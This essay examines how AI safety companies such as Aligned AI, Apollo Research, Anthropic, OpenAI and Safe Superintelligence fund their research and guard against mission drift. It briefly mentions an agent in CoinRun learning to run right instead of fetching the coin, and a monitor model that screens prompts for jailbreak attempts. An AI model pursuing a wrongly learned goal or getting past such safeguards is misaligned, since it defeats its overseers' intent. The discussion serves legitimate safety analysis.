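Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman founded Aligned AI, an Oxford company, because they expected the leading labs to adopt good alignment methods but worried that everyone else might not. They planned to develop the methods and then sell the successful ones, for example to companies that had to meet rules on fairness and reliability. They compared the future product to bridge design software, which engineers would buy even without regulation because they don't want their bridges to collapse.

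Their research began with the question of how a system should extend a goal to situations it hasn't seen. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training. An agent may learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin, and nobody can tell which it has learned until the coin is moved. In 2023, Aligned AI announced a method that helped an agent consider both possible goals.

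By 2025 Aligned AI's researchers were also working on the more immediate problem of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. They published a method in which a second language model repeatedly checks each prompt for such attempts. This is easier to explain to a buyer than research on goals, but Gray Swan and many other companies sell protection against the same attacks. Aligned AI doesn't seem to have published sales figures, so it is unclear whether its products pay for its research.

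### How product work crowds out research

In a 2023 comment under Eric Ho's post, more than two years before Apollo became a company, Marius Hobbhahn described how companies like these could drift. His first example was a startup that builds a product only to subsidise its research. When the product is in trouble, the company moves its best people onto it, because the research depends on the money it brings in. Investors and growth targets are also much more tangible than a lower risk of catastrophe.

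In his second example, a company sets out to test the most capable AI models. Only a few developers make them, while many businesses would pay for tests of ordinary systems. If three frontier developers each paid $1 million a year and 100 other businesses each paid $100,000, the other businesses would bring in more than three times as much revenue as the developers. The company could keep growing and calling itself a safety company while focusing less and less on the models it was founded to test.

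Hobbhahn also feared that these decisions are easy to justify at the time. Suppose a company starts with 20 researchers and moves a tenth of those who remain to product work each year, always to meet an urgent deadline. After five years it has about 12 researchers. By then it has investors who came for the product and engineers who joined to build it, so moving people back to research would be difficult.

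A reader replied that alignment work was short of money, so the alternative to a compromised company might be no funding at all, in which case the researcher could "work a day job and work nights on alignment". If a drifting company still funds 12 researchers who would otherwise have no funding, it has done some good.

This is a strong reply for an unusual idea or an unproven team, which was Conjecture's position in 2022. It is weaker for researchers whom donors already want to support. The nonprofit FAR.AI secured more than $30 million for 2025 and beyond, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), and UK AISI offered over £15 million for alignment research in *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). If a company hires ten researchers who would otherwise have worked full-time at a nonprofit, and they end up spending half their time on products, the field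 loses the work of five full-time researchers.

### Public benefit corporations

Founders who worry about mission drift usually start with the company's legal form. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic and OpenAI, requires directors of a public benefit corporation to consider the shareholders, the people the company affects and its stated purpose. The law doesn't specify how much weight to give each. A court would normally accept an informed decision by directors with no conflict of interest, unless no reasonable person would have made it.

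Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so a member of the public harmed by a misaligned model couldn't do so without owning shares. In a private company, those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Anthropic was valued at about $2 trillion when it listed, and 2% of that would be $40 billion, so the listing gave many more people the power to sue.

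Holders of a majority of the voting shares can also turn the company back into an ordinary one. Delaware's courts have had few chances to interpret the duty to balance interests, and they probably won't order a company to fund alignment research. At least two safety startups found that early investors didn't mind this legal form. Their acceptance makes the form easy to adopt, but it may also mean they don't expect it to cost them anything.

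### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Under the plan Anthropic published in 2023, the trustees choose a growing number of directors and eventually a majority of the board. That would give them real power, since a board can replace the chief executive or refuse to approve a product launch. But the trustees can't make these decisions themselves, and the directors they choose may later disagree with them.

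A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Anthropic included this provision in case the trust worked badly, but shareholders who disliked the trust could use it just as easily even if the trust was working as intended.

The trust has used its power to appoint directors, including Netflix's co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. It doesn't seem to have had a public conflict with Anthropic's management, so nobody outside the company knows what would happen if the trust wanted to stop a profitable model.

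### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit board did have such a conflict. In November 2023 it used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Many employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion and would have lost a lot of money if the company collapsed. They may also have thought the board was wrong, since it explained its decision so poorly. Either way, the board had formal control of the company but couldn't run it without the staff. Equity gives employees a financial reason to resist a board that puts safety first.

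In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation and its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. In agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI promised that directors would consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. These agreements are stronger than ordinary public benefit law because public officials can intervene without owning shares.

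But the foundation has its own conflict of interest. Longterm Wiki puts the foundation's stake in OpenAI at 26%, worth about $130 billion. A safety decision that lowered OpenAI's value by 10% would cost the foundation $13 billion that it could otherwise have given away.

That fortune could also be the largest cross-subsidy. The foundation already has a team for "AI resilience" under the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*. Selling 1% of its stake would raise $1.3 billion for alignment research, more than 40 times what FAR.AI secured. The foundation could spend this on research that OpenAI's managers would not approve, though the amount would still depend on OpenAI's commercial success.

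### Separate budgets and chosen investors

A company can also keep research money away from its managers. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to safety research and broke that promise, which shows how little protection a budget gives when the company can withhold it. Money in a separate charity is safer, because a US charity can't pay its surplus to owners and a donor can attach conditions to a grant. AE's foundation has this protection, but Judd Rosenblatt runs both the foundation and the consultancy, so he could still steer the research towards ideas that suit the business.

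When Apollo Research became a company, it had an outside firm value the intellectual property it was taking from its nonprofit, and paid the nonprofit that amount. This makes it harder for founders to acquire donor-funded work cheaply and profit from it. The arrangement protects money that donors have already given, but doesn't require the new company to spend anything on research.

Apollo reserves the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over concerns about safety. He has one of the board's three votes, and mission directors will have two of six when the board grows to six seats. They can make the other directors listen and can warn the public if they resign, but they can't win a vote by themselves.

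Like Conjecture before it, Apollo chose investors who say they support its mission. That support isn't legally binding, and most venture funds eventually have to repay their own investors. The first serious test usually comes when the company runs short of money or receives an offer to buy it. AE avoided this problem by having no outside investors, but it has had to fund its growth from client revenue.

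### Grants that become investments

Hobbhahn has proposed a way for a team to delay choosing between a nonprofit and a company. A funder would pay the team for about six months while it found out whether its research could become a useful safety product. If so, the team would start a public benefit corporation and the money would become an investment. If not, it would start a nonprofit and the money would count as a donation.

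Suppose a funder provides $300,000, which later converts into 5% of a company worth $6 million. If somebody bought the company for $200 million and the funder still had its 5%, it would receive $10 million, enough for 33 more grants of the same size. A funder could therefore support much more research this way than with ordinary grants if a few teams did very well.

The arrangement protects a team from having to promise a product too early. It gives no protection once the money becomes an investment, unless the contract includes other conditions. The arrangement may also bias the decision, since the founders and the funder could get rich if they conclude that the research would make a good product. An independent panel could make the decision instead. Several startup programmes, including Seldon Lab and Catalyze Impact, offer something similar, but it is too early to tell whether their companies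 will stay closer to their original purpose.

### Earning nothing for now

Safe Superintelligence tried to avoid these conflicts by having no products. Ilya Sutskever founded it in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI, with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross, who had also invested in Conjecture. They said that their only product would be a safe superintelligence, and that this would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. The company raised about $1 billion in September 2024 and another $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation in April 2025.

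If the company spent $500 million a year, $3 billion would last six years, with no customers to distract its researchers. Conjecture never had this much freedom to do research without serving customers.

But investors expect a return. To earn 20% a year, those who invested at the $32 billion valuation would need the company to be worth about $115 billion by 2032, or more if it issued new shares. Without revenue, it could reach that value only if new investors expected enormous profits later, and those expected profits would have to grow the longer it waited.

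Investors also need evidence of progress in the meantime. Leahy said in 2022 that Conjecture's investors cared more about progress than profitability. A more capable model is the most persuasive evidence for a company that promises superintelligence, while better evidence that a model is safe may be much harder to show an investor. A company with no sales could therefore face less pressure to please customers and more pressure to advance capabilities.

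Competitors add to the pressure. In 2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, and then hired Gross. That November, Sutskever said the company might release its work gradually instead of going straight to superintelligence, partly because people need to see powerful AI to understand it. This is a reasonable argument about safety, but gradual release would also give the company something to sell.
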